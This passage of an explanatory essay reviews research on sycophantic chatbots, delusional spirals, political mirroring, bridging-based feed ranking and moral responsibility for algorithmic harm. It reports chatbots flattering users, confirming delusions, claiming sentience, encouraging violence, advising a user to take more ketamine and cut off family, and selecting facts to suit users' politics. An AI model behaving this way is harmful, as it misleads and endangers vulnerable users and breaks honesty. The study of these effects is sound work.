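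An evenly divided user will therefore hear an alarming item 40% of the time, just as they would from an impartial chatbot. But this proportion rises as the user becomes more worried. Once they are more than about 71% confident that vaccines are dangerous, most of the items they hear will be alarming, and the conversation will tend to push them further from the truth. About one user in eleven hears three alarming items in a row at the start, which is enough to raise their confidence above that level.

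The example also gives the chatbot only two news items to choose from per round. With ten, it could find an alarming one more than 99% of the time, and real chatbots can draw on far more than ten facts. The user in this example never believes a false news item, but mistakenly treats the items the chatbot selected as if it had picked them at random.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested the effect of selection on 557 people, using a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. People tend to think of something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants told a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 their current guess and how confident they were. The table shows how many found the rule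 for each way the chatbot chose new examples.

| Chatbot's instructions | Found the rule |
|---|---|
| Use random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% |
| Contradict the person's guess | 14.1% |
| Praise the person, with no instruction on choosing examples | 11.8% |
| Confirm the person's guess | 8.4% |
| No special instructions | 5.9% |

The sequence 8-10-12 fits both the true rule and the wrong guess, so it doesn't help anyone tell them apart. With no special instructions, GPT-5.1 did about as badly as when told to confirm people's guesses, and it increased their confidence by a similar amount. This may not have been sycophancy, since counting up in twos is also the most obvious way to continue from 2-4-6. Telling it to praise people didn't make the results worse. Like Rathje and colleagues' third experiment, this suggests that the choice of examples matters more than the compliments.

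### Why knowing about sycophancy isn't a complete defence

Chandra and colleagues also simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic but not how often. These users judged the chatbot's reliability and the safety of vaccines at the same time. If the chatbot agreed with nearly everything, they soon noticed and stopped learning from it. A chatbot that was sycophantic only some of the time was harder to discount, because its other replies were informative. When between 10% and 50% of its replies were sycophantic, it misled these users significantly more often than an impartial chatbot did.

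Chatbots limited to true statements misled these informed users more often than chatbots that made things up, probably because selected truths make sycophancy harder to detect. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a result in economics showing that a prosecutor can raise the conviction rate by choosing how to gather evidence, even if the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing.

The remaining risk is small, though. Users who apply Bayes' rule with an accurate picture of how the chatbot might behave can become 99% sure of something false in at most about one conversation in 100, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they consider possible. For users who assume that the chatbot is impartial, the figure can be as high as half. The model is therefore mainly a warning about misplaced trust. Chandra and colleagues respond that even a very low rate would affect many people when a chatbot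 has hundreds of millions of users.

Real people don't reason as well as the simulated users. Chandra and colleagues recount the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, who began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks, he believed that he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Another user, Allan Brooks, thought he had made a major mathematical discovery. Both men eventually suspected that their chatbots were flattering them, but their delusions continued to grow.

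### Records of delusional spirals

Torres and Brooks each went through a delusional spiral, a long conversation in which a user grows steadily more confident in a false belief while the chatbot confirms it. The Human Line Project, which supports people who say chatbots have harmed them, has documented almost 300 such cases.

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people, one of whom died by suicide. A language model sorted the messages into 28 categories, and its judgements matched the researchers' almost as well as the researchers' matched one another's. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in about 21% the chatbot presented itself as sentient. About 15% of users' messages showed delusional thinking. Conversations tended to continue for much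 longer after a message that expressed romantic interest or friendship. About one time in three, when a user admitted to thinking about violence, the chatbot's reply was encouraging.

The researchers looked for people who felt a chatbot had harmed them, and excluded logs without signs of delusion. Because of this selection, the logs are evidence of what happens during a spiral, but not of how common spirals are or why they start. For example, if chatbots are just as sycophantic towards everyone else, sycophancy alone can't explain why these 19 people developed delusions and most users don't.

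The logs also don't show whether the chatbots made the delusions worse or just repeated them. People have long had delusions about radio and television without those technologies necessarily causing them. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) compared two statistical models using 390,447 messages from 19 users. In one, the user's delusional messages influenced the chatbot but not the reverse, while in the other the influence ran both ways. The second model fitted the data much better.

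The table shows the average influence of earlier delusional messages on the odds that a later message would also be delusional. The last column gives the number of messages the influenced side sent before the influence of an earlier message fell by half.

| Influence | Odds of a delusional message | Messages until half the influence was gone |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on itself | ×3.0 | 2.5 |
| User on themselves | ×1.5 | 2.4 |
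| Chatbot on user | ×1.5 | 0.8 |
| User on chatbot | ×1.3 | 0.5 |

A delusional message from the user strongly affected the chatbot at first, but the effect faded so quickly that it was weak on average. The chatbot's influence on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. The chatbot's influence on itself was the strongest overall. A chatbot writes each reply as a continuation of the conversation so far, so once it has endorsed a delusion, its own words make it more likely to do so again. Chandra and colleagues' model omits this self-influence because its chatbot responds only to the user's latest opinion.

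Mehta and colleagues tested whether the user's messages helped predict what the chatbot would write next, and vice versa. This is better evidence of cause than a simple correlation, but it isn't proof. A user whose mental health was getting worse for other reasons might send more and more delusional messages whatever the chatbot replied. An experiment to settle the question would have to try to make people delusional, which would be unethical.

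### Potential and actual harm in ordinary use

To estimate how often chatbots distort beliefs, researchers need a sample of conversations that wasn't selected for problems. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Another version of Claude rated how likely each conversation was to distort the user's beliefs. A severe rating meant, for instance, that the chatbot had confirmed a delusion or invented information. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs.

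The usual problem was that Claude validated what users already believed, for example by calling everyday coincidences proof that someone was spying on them. It seldom invented facts, so preventing fabrication would have stopped few of these cases. In most cases, users sought confirmation and built on it.

A conversation rated as having severe potential could easily have misled the user, but may not have done so. To estimate actual harm, the researchers looked for signs that users had adopted a false belief or acted on it, such as "you've opened my eyes" or a report of having confronted a supposed conspirator. These signs appeared in 0.048% of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100. About 1 in 245 conversations had moderate potential. These figures imply that roughly one in ten conversations with moderate or severe potential showed signs of actual harm.

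Sharma and colleagues think their estimate of actual harm is probably a minimum, since people may act on a false belief without telling the chatbot. But the method can also produce false alarms. These distortions were most often about what other people think or feel, and a program can't always determine from the user's account alone whether a partner really is manipulative.

The rate per conversation also differs from the rate per person. Someone who had 100 conversations would have about a 7% chance of at least one severe case if these occurred at random. But potential harm was more common among users who were in crisis, emotionally attached to Claude or inclined to treat it as an authority, so severe cases probably affect fewer people, some of them repeatedly. The researchers estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily, but this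 assumes that other chatbots and their users resemble Claude and its users.

Users' ratings would be a poor way to detect the problem. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher proportion of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings fell below average when users regretted sending a message that Claude had written for them. Someone who still holds a false belief has no reason to complain, because they haven't noticed the harm.

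Companies can combine ratings with other training signals, which may limit the damage. Sharma and colleagues used 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over users' judgement to test a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing answers by the model's scores didn't make harmful ones much more or less common.

In the conversations that users rated, potential harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, even though Anthropic reports that its newer models are less sycophantic. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started giving ratings. The researchers couldn't tell which.

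### Do chatbots push political views apart or together?

Burn-Murdoch's analysis for the Financial Times, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (March 2026), found that Grok, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek all led people with extreme views towards more moderate ones, even when the chatbot knew the user's politics. If chatbots agreed with everyone, they should instead make conservatives more conservative and liberals more liberal. The analysis used survey data from the Cooperative Election Study, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). On average, Grok drew conversations towards the centre-right, while the other three drew them towards the centre-left. All four almost never agreed with claims about rigged elections or a link between vaccines and autism.

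Other tests found that chatbots adapt to their users' political views. *AI Pandering* (2026) had language models play users with various political views and talk to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The simulated users never stated their ideology, but the chatbots inferred it. They moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations, recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The effect was strongest for users with extreme views.

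La Banca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization*, describes a test of 21 models at the University of Campinas (UNICAMP) in Brazil. Without information about the user, 20 models answered to the left of the midpoint, some only slightly, and Grok 4.1 answered to the right. When the researchers told the models that the user was left-wing or right-wing, all 21 shifted towards that side. Their answers left out facts and opinions that the user might dislike, but weren't factually wrong. Models varied widely in how far they shifted, and size alone didn't explain the differences. They adapted less on corruption and democratic institutions than on public safety and the economy, perhaps because developers have set stricter rules for the first two topics.

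Part of the conflict comes from what each test measured. The mirroring studies compared a chatbot's answers to different users, while Burn-Murdoch compared its answers with the user's own view. Suppose a chatbot's usual answer is 5 on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right), but it moves halfway towards each user. According to James Rosen-Birch, writing in UnHerd (2026), Burn-Murdoch used simulated users and calculated their final views as 80% of their original position plus 20% of the chatbot's. This calculation would give:

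| User's original view | Chatbot's answer | User's final view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 7 | 8.6 |

The chatbot mirrors its users, since its answers to them differ by 4 points, yet the gap between the users still shrinks from 8 points to 7.2. If the chatbot had answered 5 to both, the gap would have shrunk to 6.4. In this example, mirroring therefore halves the moderating effect but doesn't reverse it.

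Rosen-Birch objects that the calculation's 20% weight has no good basis, because the chatbots in the study Burn-Murdoch cited for it were told to persuade. A more basic problem is that the calculation assumes people move towards whatever answer they hear, so an answer less extreme than the user's own view always makes them more moderate. If the user at 9 treats an answer of 7 as further evidence that the right is correct, as the user in Chandra and colleagues' model would, they become more certain. Rathje and colleagues found something like this in real people, whose views became more extreme after they heard facts that supported their own side. But their chatbots had instructions to agree, while an ordinary chatbot may also present the other side.

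A chatbot's response also depends on the type of belief. Journalists and scientists have repeatedly debunked the claim that vaccines cause autism, so a chatbot has plenty of text to draw on to reject it. But nobody has published anything about whether a particular user's colleagues are plotting against them. This may be why chatbots can do well on questions about famous conspiracy theories and still validate private delusions.

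Evidence from Reddit's largest political forum suggests that chatbots can increase one kind of polarisation while reducing another. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, comments by liberals became more liberal and comments by conservatives became more conservative, but hostility and toxicity declined. Researchers who analysed millions of comments concluded that neither the 2022 midterm elections nor wider trends on Reddit were likely to explain the change, and traced it to comments written with AI, which tended to echo the post they were replying to. Even if they are right, the comments don't show what people believed, because someone who posts ChatGPT's draft may appear more partisan and more polite than they are.

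The most direct evidence about people's opinions is still Hewitt and colleagues' *DeliberationBench* experiment. Ten-minute discussions with chatbots that were not told to persuade hardly changed the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' opinions. No published experiment seems to have tested what happens when people discuss politics for months with a chatbot that remembers their views.

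## Which designs reduce the harm, and at what cost?

Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts far down users' feeds on X. A platform could also rank posts by different criteria or let users choose the ranking. Researchers have tested several such redesigns on thousands of people for months. The benefits were small, some users had slightly worse experiences, and time spent rose on one platform and fell on others.

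### How bridging-based ranking works

Bridging-based ranking predicts how people on each political side will respond to a post and favours posts that both sides are likely to approve of. Engagement-based ranking adds up predicted reactions, so a post can reach the top because one side loves it or because it makes the other side angry.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* tested a simple version called Diverse Approval:

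1. A language model rates each political post from 1 to 5 for how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Democrat would find it.
2. It does the same for an average Republican.
3. The lower of the two ratings becomes the post's bridging score.
4. Posts that score at least 3 qualify, and the system favours those with higher scores.

The table applies this rule to three posts with invented ratings.

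| Post | Democrats | Republicans | Average | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a Republican senator | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Attack on a Democratic senator | 1 | 5 | 3.0 | 1 |
| How neighbours rebuilt a flooded bridge | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 |

Ranking by the average would put the attack on the Republican senator first, while the bridging score puts the post about the flooded bridge first, although neither side loves it. If most of the platform's users were Democrats, the attack's average score across all users would be even higher, but its bridging score would still be 2.

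X uses the same idea in Community Notes, which adds a correction to a post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find the correction helpful. Meta once used a similar signal to rank comments.

A looser version ranks posts by their wording instead of predicting who will like them. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has built programs that score text for qualities such as reasoning, compassion, curiosity and respect. A feed can rank posts by the average of these scores. It can also subtract half the post's score for divisive rhetoric, such as fearmongering, and half its score for toxicity, meaning rudeness and threats. A post averaging 0.6 for the good qualities, with 0.4 for divisive rhetoric and 0.2 for toxicity, would then score 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.3.

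### Five rankings on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge began as a competition. Researchers submitted designs, a panel judged them, and the organisers tested three of the entries and two designs of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. The organisers randomly assigned each person to a control group or one of five rankings:

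- **Uprank Bridging** ordered posts and comments by Jigsaw's scores for good qualities.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** also subtracted the scores for divisive rhetoric and toxicity.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced political posts with ones that passed the two-sided test.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of posts, mostly with ones that contradicted party stereotypes, such as a report that Texas produces more solar energy than California.
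- **Add News** inserted posts from 95 news outlets, matched to the user's interests, up to 15% of the feed.

The table shows each ranking's effect compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that chance would produce less than 5% of the time.

| Ranking | Affective polarisation (SD) | Reported experience (SD) | X (minutes a day) | Facebook (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
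|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | +0.32* | −0.37* | −0.20* |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 | −0.30 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* | −0.37* | −0.22* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* | +0.06 | +0.01 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* | −0.46* | −0.14 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 | −0.38* | −0.04 |

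The fall in affective polarisation was significant only on the full index. One part of the index was the thermometer gap, the difference between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party. This gap averaged 40 degrees and narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, which wasn't quite significant. People felt slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, but neither change was significant by itself. The index also covered how comfortable people were having friends from each party.

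The organisers named ten main outcomes in advance, and the polarisation result would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for ten tests. But all five estimates are in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues had already found a similar effect on X.

Two of the rankings, Add News and the one that combined bridging with less toxicity, reduced polarisation significantly on their own. Diverse Approval, which fits the definition of bridging most closely, had no significant effect. Its margin of error includes effects as large as those of the two successful rankings, so it may still have reduced polarisation. The researchers also hadn't systematically checked whether the language model's ratings matched what Democrats and Republicans think. Still, the experiment's evidence is stronger for reducing toxic posts and adding news than for two-sided approval.

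There was no measurable change in well-being, empathy with the other side, support for political violence, or beliefs about how much violence the other side would support. Even Add News did not improve people's knowledge of the news. Trust in other people rose slightly (0.06 SD).

People reported slightly worse experiences in surveys that asked whether they had recently made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, or seen something that upset them or seemed bad for the world. The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes designs account for most of the decline. Both inserted posts from accounts that people hadn't chosen to follow, and news is often depressing.

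The increase of 0.32 minutes a day on X is only 19 seconds, but participants averaged three minutes a day there on their computers, so it is a rise of about 11%. The published overall figure matches the one for the two Jigsaw rankings combined, whereas the average of the five separate effects, weighted by group size, is an increase of about 0.13 minutes. The effect also varied by ranking. Diverse Approval reduced time on X by about 17%, so the overall increase doesn't show that bridging in general keeps people there longer. The organisers say they don't know why the effects differed between platforms.

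### Turning down the loudest accounts

*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady, Doyle and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment, published in *Nature*, in which the researchers built the feeds themselves. They used Bluesky, a social network similar to X that lets outsiders supply feeds. For eight weeks around the 2024 American election, they gave 2,000 Democrats and Republicans one of three feeds:

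- a chronological feed
- an engagement feed, which ranked posts by how likely the user was to react to them
- a redesigned feed, which also ranked by engagement but adjusted the scores of political posts.

The redesigned feed ranked political posts lower if they were toxic or came from "superposters", people who had posted more than five times in 24 hours (roughly the most active 1%). It ranked constructive political posts higher.

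In Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), Brady says the redesign gives extreme users less weight without any "top-down decision about content itself". But the published formula includes scores for toxicity and constructiveness, so the experiment can't show what would happen if a platform only reduced the weight of its most active accounts.

The engagement feed amplified political posts and moral outrage most. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* puts the increase over the chronological feed at roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight gives 57.3% for political posts after the election, so the 80% figure probably refers to outrage. Posts from strangers were more toxic than posts from accounts people followed (15.8% against 10.0% at the peak). So a platform could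 probably reduce toxicity just by showing fewer popular posts from strangers.

### What people thought others believed

Brady and colleagues expected the engagement feed to distort people's picture of everyone else, and the results were mixed. Compared with people on the chronological feed, those on the engagement feed thought their network was more hostile towards the other party, especially after the election. But although they saw more toxic posts, they thought others found such posts about 5 points less acceptable on a 100-point scale. Brady suggests that toxic posts often draw angry replies, which readers take as a sign of disapproval.

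People's estimates of how much of Bluesky's content was toxic are also hard to interpret. About 6% of posts were toxic, but people with the chronological feed guessed a far higher share. Before the election, people with the engagement feed guessed 3.75 percentage points lower, closer to the true share. So more exposure to toxic posts did not make people think toxicity was more common.

The redesigned feed contained less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed and gave people a more accurate idea of how acceptable others found toxic posts. After the election, people enjoyed Bluesky more with the redesigned feed. The redesign did not significantly change their estimates of how common toxic and political posts were, or their posting, liking and sharing. It also had no detectable effect on how extreme their opinions were on six issues, including abortion and gun control. The experiment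 was precise enough to rule out an average change of more than about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

The redesigned feed showed slightly fewer constructive posts than the engagement feed, although its formula favoured them. About a tenth of posts classed as constructive also expressed moral outrage, which the engagement feed amplified. Superposters wrote more constructive posts, on average, as well as more toxic ones, so ranking their posts lower removed some of both.

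A calmer feed can also mislead people about public opinion by making them underestimate conflict. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four experiments on a simulated platform with 7,295 people. Engagement ranking made participants overestimate how often others posted moral and emotional political content. A bridging algorithm reduced such content but led people to underestimate how common some of it was.

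### Letting users choose

A platform could let users choose how their feed is ranked, instead of choosing a better ranking for everyone. In YouGov's survey, more Americans preferred chronological feeds than algorithmic ones. But in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, where a chronological feed was one tap away, only 24% of participants were using it before the experiment. The samples differ, but the gap suggests that offering a choice has less effect than changing the default.

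Bluesky opens with a chronological feed by default. Such a default would avoid the amplification that Brady and colleagues found, because the chronological feed they studied closely matched the mix of posts on the whole platform. But in the Meta experiments, people with chronological feeds used Facebook and Instagram much less and saw more posts from untrustworthy sources. Chronological feeds also favour people who post constantly. And if Gauthier and colleagues are right about followed accounts, switching to a chronological feed does little for people who have spent years on a ranked one.

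Buttons such as "not interested" let people adjust a ranked feed, but YouTube's versions fail to stop most unwanted recommendations. The Mozilla Foundation tested them with 22,722 volunteers in *Does This Button Work?* (2022). "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, and "not interested" prevented only 11%.

A platform could also ask people which posts they want and train its ranking on the answers. The feeds that Milli and colleagues ranked by such answers contained less anger, and breaking ties in favour of less hostile posts reduced the risk of an echo chamber. But people would have to answer the questions, and the platform would have to predict their answers for billions of posts that nobody has rated.

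Outside suppliers can also provide feeds. Bluesky already offers many thousands made by its users and other developers. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* announces GreenEarth, a project to build open-source ranking software for Bluesky and related apps. Anyone could then create or subscribe to a prosocial feed without waiting for a large company to offer one.

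The number of feeds on offer doesn't show how many people use them. The Challenge's recruitment gives a rough idea of how hard it is to get people to install outside software. Of the roughly 90,700 people who passed the screening, about 17,000 installed the extension and about 9,700 (11%) kept it for a week, even though the organisers offered $10 and a chance to win $500. Confusion about when they would be paid may have put some people off, and subscribing to a feed on Bluesky is much easier than installing an extension that records what you read. Even so, optional tools are unlikely to reach most users of a platform.

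### Making chatbots less sycophantic

Developers can reduce sycophancy by testing for it before release, changing a chatbot's instructions and training it on examples where the better answer disagrees with the user. After withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy to the checks a model must pass before release. When it introduced GPT-5 that August, it reported that the share of sycophantic answers to prompts designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6%. It also acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can reduce user satisfaction.

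OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, and many users complained that the new model was cold. Within days the company gave paying users the old model back, and it soon made GPT-5 warmer. Users seemed to miss GPT-4o's flattery, but the protest doesn't measure how much, because they had other reasons to be annoyed, including losing a familiar product without warning. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in early 2026, it reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates the model's appeal, because free users couldn't choose it.

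Anthropic described a similar trade-off in *Protecting the well-being of our users* (December 2025). In simulated conversations, its newest models scored 70–85% lower for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions than a model from a few months earlier. In a harder test, each model took over real conversations in which an earlier Claude had been sycophantic. Haiku 4.5 corrected course 37% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Opus 4.5 10%. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, but found that this could feel excessive to users, so it reduced the tendency in Opus.

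The low scores on the harder test fit Mehta and colleagues' finding that a chatbot's own earlier messages are the strongest influence on whether it continues a delusion. A model can do well in new conversations and still be poor at getting out of a delusional spiral. Starting a new chat, or turning off the chatbot's memory of old ones, might therefore help more than asking it partway through a conversation to be honest, although nobody seems to have tested this on people in a spiral.

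Two studies published in 2026 found that the problem remains. Cheng and colleagues found sycophancy in all 11 models they tested, and Sharma and colleagues found that potential harm became more common in the rated conversations with Claude that they studied. Neither study isolates the effect of a developer's latest changes.

The best estimate of what a company might lose comes from Cheng and colleagues, who found a 13% difference in how likely people said they were to return for advice. But they compared flattery with criticism. A company would presumably lose less with a chatbot that agreed with users only when they were right.

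Companies might also be able to build chatbots that stay friendly while arguing against users' views, as Hruschka and Appel's receptive chatbot did. But in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic* (2025), Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher found that models trained to sound warmer made more factual errors and more often agreed with users' false beliefs, particularly when the user sounded sad. Developers can separate warmth from agreement, but they probably have to train models to correct false beliefs as well as to sound warm.

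Instructions to be accurate offer only partial protection, and warnings about bias offered none in the writing-assistant experiment.

### Are such small effects worth having?

A change of 1.5 degrees is small relative to a 40-degree gap, but the Challenge's organisers say it offsets around two and a half years' growth in American affective polarisation. They expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking. Their extension worked only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. If everyone had the new feed, people who became less polarised might share less polarising posts, and politicians and journalists might change their style to suit it.

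These are good reasons to think the experiment underestimates the effect, but it didn't test any of them. If someone did half their browsing on a computer and the effect grew in proportion to exposure, the full effect would be 3 degrees, still a small part of the gap. Politicians' adjustments could also go wrong, since people could learn to write posts that sound compassionate and score well with Jigsaw's programs without being any less divisive.

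The organisers also point out that a ranking can run indefinitely. One-off measures, such as watching a video or talking to an opponent, narrow the gap by an average of 5.4 degrees, but the effect fades. Ranking does have an advantage here, because a platform can apply it to hundreds of millions of people at little extra cost per person. The organisers add that the effects might compound, but the published analysis gives one average effect for the surveys before and after the election, so it doesn't show whether the effect was growing.

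A more serious difficulty is that the Challenge found no change in support for political violence. A kinder view of the other party matters mainly because it might prevent outcomes such as violence. Small average effects can be worth having if the redesign is cheap and does no harm elsewhere, but they are weak evidence that it would prevent the worst outcomes.

### Would a company adopt them?

The Challenge's paper argues that nobody should assume existing feeds strike the best balance between profit and social benefit. On X, its combined bridging and anti-toxicity ranking reduced polarisation and increased the time people spent, which supports this argument. On Facebook, however, the five rankings together reduced time spent by 0.37 minutes from an average of about five and a half, or roughly 7%, which is a large drop for a company that sells advertising. The extension couldn't measure whether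 people made up the time on their phones.

Brady argues that platforms have focused too much on short-term engagement and may start to lose users because of it. The Bluesky participants enjoyed the redesigned feed more, which is encouraging. But the researchers required them to log in twice a day and react to something at least three times a week, so the experiment couldn't show whether the redesign would have led them to use Bluesky more or less if left alone. The incentive looks worse for chatbots, because people enjoy agreement and often can't tell that it has misled them.

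Companies sometimes give up engagement to protect their reputation, as Meta did when it changed Facebook's ranking around the 2020 election. But those changes were temporary. On the current evidence, a company might adopt redesigns that reduce engagement slightly, but would probably need outside pressure to keep those that reduce it more.

### Redesign is also influence

Someone who objects to platforms shaping people's feelings for profit might also object to researchers shaping them for social harmony. Reviewers of Brady and colleagues' original plan raised a similar objection. The researchers had called their feed "representative", but in the published reviews one referee said it looked more like a feed intended to reduce polarisation, and thought a truly representative feed might be the most polarising of all. A second referee noted that if the aim was to represent what people post, the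 researchers could pick posts at random.

Defenders of bridging feeds usually point out, correctly, that no feed is neutral. A chronological feed favours people who post often, and an engagement feed favours whatever draws a reaction, so a platform influences its users whichever it chooses. That justifies making some choice, but it doesn't show that a bridging feed is the right one.

The Challenge's organisers say they want to make conflict constructive, not eliminate it or enforce agreement. Their rankings don't favour either party, and users can still read and write angry posts. But each method relies on contestable judgements. Add News chooses its outlets using two organisations' reliability ratings, and Jigsaw's programs learned what counts as "respect" from human raters.

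The two-sided rule also gives each side a veto. Suppose a journalist proves that a senator took bribes, and the senator's supporters rate the story 1 out of 5. Its bridging score is then 1, the same as a baseless smear's, even if everyone else rates it 5. Campaigns for unpopular minorities would face the same obstacle. A platform could reduce this problem by using bridging for only part of the feed and exempting accurate news, but it would then need someone to decide what is accurate.

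How a redesign works also affects whether it counts as manipulation. Showing someone a true fact that contradicts a stereotype is persuasion, because it gives them a reason they can examine. Reordering posts by tone is harder to classify, since it may change people's feelings without telling them anything new about their opponents. A penalty for preference shifts would not settle whether reordering is manipulation, because it would treat a fall in hostility like any other shift.

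Telling users how their feed works answers part of the objection. Brady and colleagues promised to explain the feed to participants once the study ended, and offered to let them keep it. A platform could explain its feed from the start and make it easy to switch. Feeds that people choose are the easiest to defend on these grounds, but the people who choose a feed designed to reduce hostility may well be those who need it least. Making that feed the default would reach everyone else, including many who never agreed to a feed meant to improve their feelings about politics.

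## Who is morally responsible for the effects?

A company that makes one feed the default for millions of people causes some of the feed's effects, but someone can cause harm without deserving blame for it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of a scientist who gets a fly in her eye, stumbles and drops a glass tube of poison, killing many of her colleagues. She caused the deaths, but most people would blame her only if she had dropped the tube on purpose.

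### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person can be blamed for an action only if they had enough control over it and were aware of what they were doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes one standard view, on which control means that the person could have acted differently.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with John, a gym employee who presses a button on the wall. The button starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. On most views he loses it if his ignorance was his own fault, for instance because he didn't read the warning sign above the button. Philosophers disagree about how much he must have foreseen to be responsible.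 Some say he must have realised that Mary might break her arm, while others think he only needed to realise that somebody might get hurt.

Machine learning makes both conditions harder to meet. The engineers of a feed choose its training data and the weight of each reaction, but they don't choose which posts a particular user sees. The model may also learn patterns they didn't foresee, such as that certain users reply most to posts that insult them. If nobody chose or expected the model's behaviour, it is unclear whom to blame.

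### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which nobody seems to meet the usual conditions of blame, because nobody controlled or foresaw what the system did. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines create such gaps. With an ordinary product, the manufacturer specifies how it will behave, which lets the user control it. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

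A machine that keeps learning after the sale fits neither case, because its behaviour comes partly from its surroundings. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible, but can't predict this failure. A system that learns by trial and error also has to make some errors to learn. Matthias thinks giving up such machines is unrealistic, so society must find a way to deal with harms for which it would be unjust to blame anyone.

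Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers. He treats this as a separate point, but it is the main one for feeds and chatbots, since somebody decides to release them. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* compares whoever decides to use an autonomous weapon or car to a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control during the seizure but knew the risk and chose to drive. With a feed, the platform usually decides to use the system, since it both builds and runs it. On this view, a company that releases a system it can't predict is responsible for that choice, provided it could have foreseen the kind of harm that followed.

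The size of these systems makes harm easier to foresee. Matthias dismisses statistics as an answer, because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly doesn't guarantee that a particular lift will. But a company with hundreds of millions of users can foresee harm without knowing which of them will suffer it. In Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. If such conversations occur independently at that rate, a million conversations will include about 770 of them, and chance will rarely move the total by more than 55.

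Blaming people for harm they should have foreseen, but didn't, means blaming them for negligence. Some philosophers, including Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen, have argued that this is rarely fair. They hold that people are to blame for their ignorance only if it results from something they knew was wrong at the time, such as skipping a safety check they knew they ought to make, and many careless people never knowingly do wrong in this way. Critics reply with everyday cases, such as a babysitter who forgets about a child's allergy and feeds the child the wrong food, and who seems blameworthy even though the danger never came to mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports the objection that, on this view, people could escape blame by not thinking about whether they were doing wrong. This objection is especially strong for companies because they can decide which effects to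 measure.

A gap in responsibility remains where nobody could reasonably have foreseen the harm, as the 2025 chapter accepts, but such gaps tend to close as published findings make the harm foreseeable. The first company to train a chatbot on users' approval might not have foreseen that the chatbot would learn to flatter them, but a company that does the same after researchers have published that result can't claim the flattery was unforeseeable.

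### Many hands

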